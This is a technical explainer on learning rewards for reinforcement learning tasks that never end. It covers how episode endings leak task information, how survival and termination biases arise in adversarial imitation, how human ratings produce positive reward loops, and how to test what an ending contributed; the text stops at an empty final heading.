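# Learning a reward for tasks that never end: success and failure signals without goal or trap states

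## What episodic and continuing tasks are, and how rewards are learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to maximize the total reward. A programmer can write the reward for a board game by hand, giving one for a win and zero otherwise. Hardly anyone can write a good formula for folding laundry, so engineers instead create a learned reward by fitting a reward function to data from people, such as recordings of the job done well or verdicts on the agent's attempts.

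Many reward-learning methods assume that every attempt ends in success or failure. They infer the reward from that outcome, giving high values to states that tend to come before a success and low values to states that tend to come before a failure. A robot that works continuously or a controller in a chemical plant never reaches such an ending, so a designer who wants to learn a reward for it needs another source of information.

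### States, actions and what the agent adds up

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action.

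The usual quantity to maximise is the discounted return, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in essence as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. Discounting also favours earlier rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting treats even a never-ending task as if it might end. Murphy notes that it amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to an expected length of about 100 steps.

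The other common quantity is the average reward. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ and chooses by the current state alone, Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

$$r(\pi, s) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n\,]}{n}$$

The average reward is the limit of the expected reward per step over the first $n$ steps as $n$ goes to infinity. Later rewards are not discounted, and the rewards from any finite stretch at the start do not affect the limit.

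### Endings, resets and recordings that stop

An episodic task is divided into separate attempts, called episodes, and the agent starts over after each one. In a continuing task (also called "continual" or "continuous"), the agent acts indefinitely and all later reward counts. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give inventory management and portfolio management as examples. Nobody can reset a market to its starting state. Episodic tasks are still the default, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe reinforcement learning algorithms as generally based on an episodic process.

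An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, which is modeled as an absorbing state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward from then on. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this device has little to do with the physical task. In White's example, the agent moves along a chain of three states with a reward of -1 per step, and moving right from the third state finishes the episode. The textbook version adds a fourth, absorbing state, and in practice the software then moves the agent back to the first state for another try. White removes the extra state, makes the last move lead directly to the first state, and sets the discount factor to zero for that transition only. The returns are the same. So whether a task is episodic depends partly on which rewards the designer decides to stop counting.

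An agent can learn different behaviour depending on whether a reset, which returns it or its surroundings to a starting state, is treated as an ending. Wan and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that were reset whenever they were about to fall or had flipped over, with a penalty of 10 reward points per reset. They trained each robot on an episodic version of the task, which counted rewards only up to the reset, and on a continuing version, which also counted the rewards after it. (*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) makes the same conversion by recording the reset as an ordinary transition from the last state before it to the first state after it.) With soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, the humanoid robot trained on the continuing version earned 8.01 per step and needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps, while the one trained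 on the episodic version earned 6.16 and needed between one and two. In the continuing version, falling was sometimes worth the penalty because the robot could keep earning rewards after the reset. Most of the other pairings of robot and algorithm also earned more in the continuing version.

Resets also make learning easier, which is separate from what the task rewards. In five further simulated tasks, Wan and colleagues removed resets, then added random ones with a probability of at most 0.01 per step. Overall, the policies were much better with the random resets. A humanoid learning to stand up had stayed in one poor posture for long periods, and the resets got it out of that posture. An agent that has to learn while in use, without resets, doesn't get this help.

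Truncation is different again. It means cutting a run off after a fixed number of steps, though nothing in the task has ended. Gymnasium, a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, signals truncation separately from termination, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain why. After a terminal state there is no more reward to come, so the value of what follows is zero. After a truncation the agent could have gone on earning, so the algorithm has to fill in an estimate of what it would have earned. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as a target $y$ for the value of a state, after a step that pays $r$ and leads to state $s'$:

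$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{v}(s')$ is the current estimate of the return from $s'$.

A toy problem from Pardo and colleagues shows the difference between a task that ends and a recording that ends. The agent starts in state A, where waiting gives no reward. It can jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it can never leave B and receives a reward of -1 at every step afterwards. If the task really stops after $T$ steps, the agent does best to wait in A and jump at the last step. If only the recording stops, the jump gives a single reward of 1 followed by endless penalties.

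The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Pardo and colleagues trained one agent for a real limit of 300 steps and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. They trained another agent on runs of only 200 steps but applied the rule above at each cut, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. An agent can therefore learn endless behaviour from short runs, provided that the learning algorithm does not treat the cut as the end of the task.

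### Goal states, trap states and the opposite condition

A goal state is a terminal state that means success. Its counterpart is the trap state, from which no action can ever lead to a goal. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, give the example of a robot that pushes an object off the table it was meant to push it across. They define the set of trap states as

$$S_{\text{trap}} = \Big\{ s \in S \setminus S_{\text{goal}} \;:\; \sum_{s' \in S_{\text{trap}}} P(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \ \text{for every action } a \Big\}$$

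In words, a trap state is a non-goal state in which every action is certain to lead to a trap state. The set of trap states appears on both sides of the definition, so more than one set can satisfy it (the empty set always does). The useful choice is the largest such set, which contains exactly the states from which no goal can be reached.

On that reading, whether a state is a trap depends on the goals, and Li and colleagues assume that there is at least one. Without a goal, every state is a trap, because no state the agent can reach is a goal. A robot doing its job and a robot stuck under a staircase would both count as trapped, so the term would no longer distinguish between states.

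Many continuing tasks are weakly communicating, which is close to the opposite of having a trap. Wan, Yu and Sutton define a weakly communicating process as one with a single group of states that no action leads out of and within which some policy connects any state to any other. All remaining states are transient, meaning that the agent eventually stops returning to them whatever it does. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) uses the same conditions and credits them to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on decision processes. In such a process the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state, so no single mistake can lower what the agent could still achieve in the long run.

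Hopper does not meet the condition, because it cannot get up once it has fallen. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu left Hopper out of their reset-free tests, and they widened a simulated four-legged robot's range of leg movement so that it could right itself after flipping over. They point out that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy without the condition, since the agent may enter a bad region it cannot leave.

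Suppose the designer of a weakly communicating task picks a state in the connected group as the goal, without making it terminal. Every state can reach this goal, so no state is a trap. If the task has no goal, every state is a trap. Either way, the distinction between traps and other states cannot rank the states the agent spends its time in. An endless task can still have a part where the idea of a trap is useful. For example, a plant controller runs without end but can wreck the plant.

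### What people supply to a reward learner

Five kinds of data recur in the literature.

- Demonstrations are recordings of an expert at work. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that best explains them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.
- A success or failure label is a verdict on a whole attempt, which an algorithm then spreads over the steps. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the reward at each step is the probability, given the run so far, that the attempt will end in success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) models success as entry into a terminal state, with zero reward for the rest of the episode.
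- For a comparison, a person looks at two segments, short stretches of behaviour, and picks the better one. The usual model makes segment 1 the likelier choice the more its summed reward exceeds that of segment 2. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, write the probability as $e^{\beta R_1} / (e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses.
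- A rating scores one run or segment without setting it against another, an approach that White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, treat ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" as ordered classes.
- Constraint violations show what the agent must avoid. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, learn a cost for each step from labels that record only whether a run has broken an unstated rule so far, and they assume that later actions cannot undo a violation. Liu and colleagues survey methods that infer the rules from expert demonstrations instead.

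Some kinds of human feedback depend more than others on a task ending. A person can compare or rate ten-minute clips from a run that never stops, but cannot report the run's final outcome.

### The delivery robot

As an example, we use a robot that carries parcels around a large site day and night. To keep the arithmetic simple, we model it with two states, working and stuck, and fixed probabilities of moving between them each minute.

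| State now | Working next minute | Stuck next minute |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Stuck | 0.10 | 0.90 |

On average it works for 100 minutes before getting stuck and then waits 10 minutes to get free, so in the long run it spends one minute in eleven stuck. It never makes a final delivery or fails permanently. Each state leads to the other, so the process is weakly communicating and "stuck" is not a trap.

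Dividing the run into hours does not create an ending that shows whether the robot succeeded. If the robot is working at the start of an hour, it has about a 45 percent chance of getting stuck at least once during that hour, but only a 9 percent chance of being stuck at the end. Someone who judged each hour by its last minute would miss four in five of the hours that contained a breakdown.

One option is to treat each delivery as an episode and label it a success or failure. This approach can work very well when the work divides into units that can be judged separately. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot at the company Physical Intelligence on trials labelled this way, and it then made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. But a delivery robot that arrives on time with a flat battery, in a corner it cannot back out of, would also count as successful, even though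 it has created a problem for the next delivery. Towers and colleagues describe the same effect in a racing game, where a car that would crash just after the finish line loses nothing if the race truly ends there. The delivery robot always has to keep driving, which leaves open what should count as success or failure for it.

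## Finding out what the ending contributed

Before applying a reward-learning method developed on tasks that end to one that doesn't, a designer should find out how much of the method's success came from the endings. Sometimes nearly all of it did. The point where a run stops carries information about the task even if nobody labels it as good or bad, and an algorithm that has learned almost nothing from people can score well using that information alone.

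### Tasks that one bit can solve

The documentation for the software library imitation, whose algorithms learn from demonstrations and preferences, warns against testing such algorithms on tasks whose runs vary in length, such as the standard exercises CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the run ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it reaches the top of one, which ends the run.

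If the CartPole agent receives the same positive reward at every step, it does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. If the MountainCar agent receives the same negative reward at every step, it does best by reaching the top quickly. Both are the intended tasks, so a reward learner only has to get the sign of the reward right, which is one bit of information. The rule that ends a CartPole run already specifies which states are bad.

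Video games leak information in the same way. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score from an artificial reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 at death. To measure what agents learn from curiosity alone, the study withheld the end-of-game signal. Death was then treated like any other transition, and an agent had reason to avoid it only if what followed was boring.

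Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the same precaution when they trained agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They had found that the rules for ending a run revealed part of the task even when the agent could not see the reward. They wanted the agent to be guided only by human feedback, so they removed variable-length runs. In the simulated robot tasks, a run no longer stopped when the robot fell over. Instead, the true reward included a penalty for leaving the normal range of postures, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. Atari games still restarted when they ended, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or finished a game, so it experienced one continuous run.

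By default, the imitation library now stops with an error if a user trains an adversarial or preference-based method on runs of variable length. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state and does not use the length of a run. Users can switch the check off, and the documentation gives an example where that may be reasonable, in which the run ends if a robot falls over but the task is to solve a Rubik's cube. The ending then reveals only a small part of what the robot has to learn. The recommended alternative is a fixed run length, and the library does not support endless runs.

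### Adding a constant to every step

The sign matters so much because a constant has different effects on runs of different lengths. Take a run of $L$ steps whose rewards sum to $S$, and add a reward offset $c$ to every step. The new total is

$$S' = S + cL$$

The terminal state still gives zero reward, so the offset $c$ stops accumulating when the run ends. A positive offset favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs. If every step has a reward of -1, a route that finishes in 3 steps scores -3 and one that finishes in 10 scores -10, so the agent takes the short route. Any offset above 1 reverses that order. With $c = 2$, the scores become +3 and +10, so the agent takes the long route.

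Discounting weakens the effect without removing it. The offset then adds $c(1-\gamma^L)/(1-\gamma)$, which still grows with $L$ when $c$ is positive.

In a continuing task, every run is infinitely long under any policy. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward therefore adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every discounted return and $c$ to every average reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, an offset of 2 raises every return by 200. An ending gives the reward scale a zero point, because the reward after the end stays at zero while the offset shifts all the others. The level of those other rewards relative to zero then determines whether the agent gets a higher return by continuing or by ending the run.

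Suppose the delivery robot's training runs stop whenever it gets stuck, and the learned reward is a useless constant of 1 per minute. The robot still has a reason to avoid getting stuck. If it makes its rounds with a 1 percent chance of getting stuck each minute, its expected return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 50. If it stays parked and never gets stuck, its return is 100. An engineer who saw it get stuck less often might wrongly think that the learned reward was working. If the runs continue through the stuck periods, the same constant gives every policy a return of 100, and the robot learns nothing from it.

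Human data often don't determine the reward's offset. When a person compares two segments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both sums equally, so the predicted choice stays the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) resolves this by including segments in which the task ends early. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to a mean of zero because their comparisons did not determine the offset. This arbitrary choice has no effect on which policy is best in a continuing task, but in a task with endings it could have determined whether the agent delayed the ending or hurried towards it.

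### Agents that linger and agents that quit

Adversarial imitation learning shows both effects, because its most common reward formulas have a fixed sign. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward the more its steps look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Two common rewards are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

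*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through a task with three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and a goal. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal, whereas another agent goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, and to $s_2$ again before reaching the goal.

- The move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so $D = 1/2$.
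- The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so $D = 2/3$.
- The expert never moves back from $s_2$ to $s_1$, so $D = 0$.

With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and logarithms to base 10, which reproduce the paper's figures, these moves pay 0.301, 0.477 and 0. (Another base would multiply all the rewards by the same factor.) At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two returns are

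$$\begin{aligned} \text{direct path:} &\quad 0.301 + 0.99 \times 0.477 \approx 0.77 \\ \text{with the loop:} &\quad 0.301 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.301 + 0.99^3 \times 0.477 \approx 1.06 \end{aligned}$$

The agent gets more reward by delaying than by doing what the expert did. The direct path would yield more only if the reward for moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$ were less than about 2 percent of the reward for moving to the goal.

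These are the rewards at one moment in training. If the agent stopped finishing the task, only the expert would make the move to the goal, so the reward for that move would rise until the agent started finishing again. This may be why, in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) saw every adversarial method they tried on a simulated moon lander alternate between hovering and landing during training.

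In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the preference for staying in the task survival bias. They show that it can arise even with a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other action. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This yields a higher return than finishing whenever $\gamma > 1 - \gamma^2$, which is true for any discount factor above about 0.618, and practitioners usually set it near 0.99.

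The opposite fault is termination bias. With $\log D$, every step gives a negative reward, so the agent does best to end the run as quickly as possible. If reaching the goal is the only way to end the run, the agent looks competent. But if falling into a pit also ends the run, and the pit is closer, the agent may head for the pit.

A reward with a fixed sign can also make a method look good when it has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues gave Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, an untrained discriminator that output $D = 1/2$ at every step, so the reward was a positive constant. Hopper's run ends when it falls, so it earned more reward by staying up longer. With this constant reward alone, it reached about a third of the expert's score. Behavioural cloning, which was trained on the expert's demonstrations, scored lower.

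### A learned reward for the state after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed to learn the zero point from the data as well. Their method adds an absorbing state to the end of every finished run, the expert's and the agent's alike, and marks it with an extra input to the discriminator. The discriminator then assigns this state a reward $r_a$ like any other, and the return from the last real step becomes

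$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

If the expert's runs end and the agent's don't, being finished becomes a mark of the expert and earns a high reward. In the three-state example, with the other rewards held fixed, the direct path wins as soon as $r_a$ exceeds about 0.15 per step. A discriminator that could not tell the expert from the agent in the absorbing state would already pay 0.30. (In practice the method lets the learning algorithm build up the sum step by step, because the closed formula was much less stable.)

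A simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible. With the positive reward, it learned quickly when the repair was applied but failed completely without it, even with 600 human demonstrations.

It works less well when a run can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested it on five small grid puzzles. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the run. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the run, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the run even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the run ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The table gives the share of successful runs.

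| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, with absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
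| Learned, either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Empty, a constant negative reward does as well as a reward learned from 1,000 expert runs, so success there is no evidence that a method has learned anything from the expert. In RedBlueDoors, the constant reward fails every time. The absorbing-state reward does poorly in GoToDoor, and Jena and colleagues suggest this is because it rewards the agent for finishing, regardless of which door ended the run. They wrote their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, which may account for some of the poor performance.

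The best row uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that early in training the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy agent, so most rewards under this formula are negative and the agent learns to end its runs early. This does the most harm in tasks where the agent has to survive, such as Hopper, and Jena and colleagues did not test any of those.

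Another objection, from the documentation for the imitation library, is that the absorbing-state reward corrects the bias but does not stop the leak, because all the algorithms can then exploit the ending equally well.

The repair cannot be applied directly to a continuing task. No run enters an absorbing state, so the discriminator has no examples from which to learn $r_a$, and there is no last step at which to add it. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they switched off every ending in their moon-landing task. To test the repair, they built another version in which a successful landing still ended the run.

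The continuing task doesn't need this repair, because adding an offset to the reward cannot change how its policies rank. In a continuing task with finitely many states, every policy keeps returning to some of them, so a loop with positive reward, such as the delivery robot's daily round, is not a fault in itself. But the reward is still wrong if it favours another loop over the one the designer wanted.

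### The same task taught with and without an ending

Ratings have the same problem with the zero point. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people teach an agent by reward and punishment, and ran the same task with and without an ending.

The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (-1). Faster pressing makes the feedback stronger. Since people react with a delay, the algorithm in the main task credits each press to what the agent was doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. It then fits a reward for each state and action, and the agent plans with this learned reward while the trainer keeps pressing keys. The trainer can give these ratings without a final outcome, but pressing the reward key to mean "good move" doesn't show whether a good move is worth more than being finished.

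People also tend to reward agents more than they punish them. Knox and Stone looked at 46 trainers from earlier experiments, 27 who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught one the mountain-car task. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the remaining one gave equal amounts. The 45 included all eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

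Generous ratings create positive loops, which are repeatable circuits of states whose learned rewards sum to more than zero. At $\gamma = 1$, an agent can get an infinite return by repeating the loop forever, so no finite reward at the goal can give it a higher return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop that gives 0.5 per step has a return of about 50, which is hard to exceed with key presses that give 1 each.

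Knox and Stone first took the 19 reward models from the mountain-car trainers and trained new agents on them at different discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 models led to the same result. Yet for every model, the agent collected more of the predicted human reward at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, where it considered only the next reward. However, the trainers had originally taught agents that considered only the next reward, and they may have adapted their ratings to that.

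The main experiment removed this mismatch by having the agent use its assigned discount factor throughout. Online workers taught the agent to walk through a 30-cell maze whose shortest route to the goal was 19 steps. Training stopped after five arrivals at the goal or 300 steps. When the task ended at the goal, success fell as the discount factor rose, and the agents that never arrived had received the most positive ratings. Some trainers noticed that praise did not help, and one wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

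Of the 42 reward models from this experiment, 35 (83.3 percent) contained at least one positive loop. The paper's results and Knox and Stone's earlier report, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, both give this percentage. The count does not support the 86.6 percent in the paper's summary or the 66.7 percent in Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. In the original results, 66.7 percent is the share of trainers whose ratings were mostly positive. Even among the trainers who gave mostly negative ratings, half had created a positive loop.

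Making every rating negative would remove the loops. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a goal and would stop the trainer from marking an ending as a failure.

They instead made the task continuing, so that an agent that reached the goal returned to the start and its later rewards still counted. Reaching the goal was now in effect worth whatever reward the agent could expect from another attempt, so it no longer lost anything by finishing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal all five times. At 0.9, 14 of 20 did, and at 1, which suits a continuing task poorly, 12 of 23 did. Below 1, the discount factor made no significant difference to success. Agents with more positive ratings now tended to do better, at least up to $\gamma = 0.9$.

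The two versions ran at different times with different workers, so their exact success rates can only be compared roughly. Even at $\gamma = 0$, where an ending cannot affect the agent, the two experiments differed somewhat, though not significantly.

Knox and Stone also tested what the successful agents had learned. They blocked the usual route two cells before the goal and gave each agent 100 steps to find another way. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 9 of 19 agents succeeded, compared with 1 of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 1 of 12 at $\gamma = 1$ and none at lower values. When they started the agents from ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 agents at $\gamma = 0.99$ reached the goal from all ten. Far-sighted agents can therefore learn the goal's location from ratings, and not only which moves the trainer liked. This is useful for a continuing task, where conditions change while the agent is working,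 but more than half of the agents at $\gamma = 0.99$ still failed when the route was blocked.

### When the agent updates mostly nearby states

In these maze experiments the agent could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. Most real tasks have far too many states for that. Knox and Stone therefore tried a second planning algorithm, which looks up to 40 steps ahead from the agent's current state, so that nearby states get most of the updates.

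In the continuing maze at $\gamma = 0.99$, agents using the second algorithm took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for agents that updated every cell. Knox and Stone suspect that generous ratings were again the cause. All values started at zero, so positive ratings gave the states that the agent had already updated higher values than those it had not. The agent kept returning to familiar cells and rarely came near the goal, so the trainer had few chances to rate its moves there.

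This does not contradict the offset derivation, which shows only which policy is best, not how easily an agent finds it. Knox and Stone suggest initializing the learned reward model to predict an estimate of the average reward instead of zero, though they did not test this. A related technique, reward centering, subtracts the average from every reward.

With the second algorithm, removing the ending no longer gave a clear gain in the maze. Agents relapsed less often after a perfect run in the continuing version (about four in eleven) than in the episodic version (seven in nine), which hints at a gain. The result was clearer in the mountain-car models, whose learning algorithm also favours nearby states. At every discount factor from 0.3 up, the car reached the top sooner in the continuing version, by 153 steps per attempt at $\gamma = 0.99$. But its performance still fell as the discount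 factor rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9.

A last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. It tested all four combinations of algorithm and ending at $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes them easier to compare than the earlier studies. Agents that updated every cell did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one. But in the episodic version, the algorithm that favoured nearby states beat the one that updated every cell. Knox and Stone attribute this to the weaker planner being worse at finding the positive loops. A badly specified reward can therefore seem acceptable to a designer until someone installs a better planner.

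Knox and Stone recommended agents that look only a short way ahead for the applications of the time, because the bias toward nearby states would be hard to avoid in larger tasks. They saw far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as the more promising direction for research.

### A test the designer can run

The simplest way to find out what an ending contributed is to remove it and measure how much performance remains. This requires an episodic version of the task on which the reward learner already works.

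A test that takes less work is worth running first. It keeps the endings and replaces the learned reward with a constant, once with +1 and once with -1. If either constant does about as well as the learned reward, the score is weak evidence of what the method learned from people. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes a pair that exposes the same bias in an algorithm. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in one task and -1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well on the second task and badly on the first, so passing only one proves little.

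In the main test, every run has the same length, whatever the agent does. A robot that falls stays on the floor until time runs out. After a success, the agent can either stay at the goal or return to the start for another attempt. This choice can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* advises researchers who force a fixed length to explain the bias they introduce. If the real task is continuing, the designer should let the next job begin and keep counting the reward.

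For the test to be reliable, the learning algorithm has to treat the time limit as truncation, or the limit becomes a new ending. The designer also has to score the agent by how well it does the job, not by the learned reward. In the mountain-car study, the learned reward was higher for agents that never reached the top.

Wang and colleagues' moon lander task illustrates such a test. The task normally ends when the craft crashes, flies out of view or lands. With these endings and ten human demonstrations, two versions of GAIL scored 258 and 251, about the same as the human expert's 254. Wang and colleagues' own method, which gives less reward for steps unlike any in the demonstrations, scored 263 in its better version. These scores are too close to show which method is better.

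They then removed all the endings and let every run continue to the time limit. The two versions of GAIL fell to 170 and -69 (the paper's two tables list these scores for opposite versions), while the better version of their own method still scored 257. GAIL had learned to land from some starting positions and to hover over the landing site from others.

Wang and colleagues think the hovering that remained during training with their own method probably occurred because its reward was never negative. The offset derivation makes this doubtful, since all the runs had the same length and subtracting a constant would have made the reward negative without changing which behaviour had the highest total reward. Their measurements suggest a more likely cause, at least for GAIL's failures. GAIL's learned reward for sitting still on the ground was only slightly higher than its reward for firing an engine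 there.

Some learning algorithms depend on the end-of-episode signal themselves, so a drop in performance does not prove that the reward was at fault. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) shows this in Catch, a small ball-and-paddle game, where the agent receives the game's own reward. When the experimenters hid the end-of-episode signal from A2C, a standard algorithm, its normalised score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007, although the game still reset. An artificial signal every 29 steps restored the score to 0.992. In a version of the game that never ends, A2C scored 0.006, while another algorithm, Disco, scored 0.939.

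The test therefore needs a control that uses the same algorithm and the same fixed-length runs, but with a hand-written reward instead of the learned one. If the control also fails, the designer should change the learning algorithm before concluding that the reward is at fault. If only the learned reward fails, the ending was supplying information that the human data did not contain, and the designer will have to get that information from people in some other way.

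## Choosing what the agent adds up over unending time

An agent's behaviour depends on both its reward function and how the designer chooses to add up the rewards. If a task ends, the agent can sum them. In a continuing task that sum usually grows without limit, so the designer has to use the discounted return, the average reward or the total over a window of fixed length. The same learned reward can lead to different behaviour under each of these measures.

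In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) describe an agent at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after a delay of five steps. Suppose both routes return to the fork after five steps, and the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth. Always going left then averages 0.2 per step, and always going right averages 0.4. But an agent that discounts future rewards goes left whenever $2\gamma^4 < 1$, which is true for any discount factor $\gamma$ below about 0.84. An agent that adds up rewards over only the first four steps after the fork also goes left.

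Discounting works if the consequences that matter arrive within roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A fixed window works if the state at its end doesn't affect later reward. But if the delivery robot is scored by the hour, it has no reason to recharge in the last ten minutes. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) fixes this by requiring the agent to return to its starting distribution of states by the end of each window. The robot would then have to finish each hour about as well charged as it began. Since every window starts from the same distribution, the total for one window divided by its length is also the long-run average.

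The average reward has the opposite weakness. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out that it does not reflect a policy's early performance. A robot that stays parked for its first year and then works normally has the same average as one that starts today. The differential value recovers some of this lost information by measuring how much more total reward a state leads to than the long-run average would give. If the delivery robot earns 1 for each working minute, its average reward is 10/11 (about 0.91). Its differential value is 0.83 when working and -8.26 when stuck, so getting stuck once loses about nine minutes of work.

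### Why discounting may leave no best policy

Under discounting, a policy normally counts as optimal if its value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Large tasks have too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, typically a neural network that cannot represent every policy. The agent then usually cannot represent the optimal policy and has to use the best one it can represent.

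Naik and colleagues argue that there is usually no such best policy. Suppose the delivery robot should wait at a busy loading bay and leave a quiet one, but cannot tell them apart. "Always wait" may have the higher discounted value at the busy bay, and "always leave" at the quiet one. Neither policy is better in every state, so the definition does not rank them.

To rank all policies, the designer needs a single number for each, such as a weighted average of its values across states. Naik and colleagues consider three sets of weights:

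- Weighting by the starting states favours the beginning of the agent's life, and the agent may never see those states again.
- Weighting by the stationary distribution, the share of time the policy spends in each state, gives the average reward again, as the next derivation shows.
- Any other fixed weights are extra information that the designer has to supply, and they amount to testing the agent on a different task.

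The third option weakens the claim in the paper's title, because discounted control with fixed weights is a proper optimisation problem, though perhaps not the one the designer cares about. The average reward can also fail to rank policies. If a policy settles into one of two separate loops depending on where it starts, it has two averages, and another policy may do better from one starting state and worse from another. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting state.

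### The discounting identity

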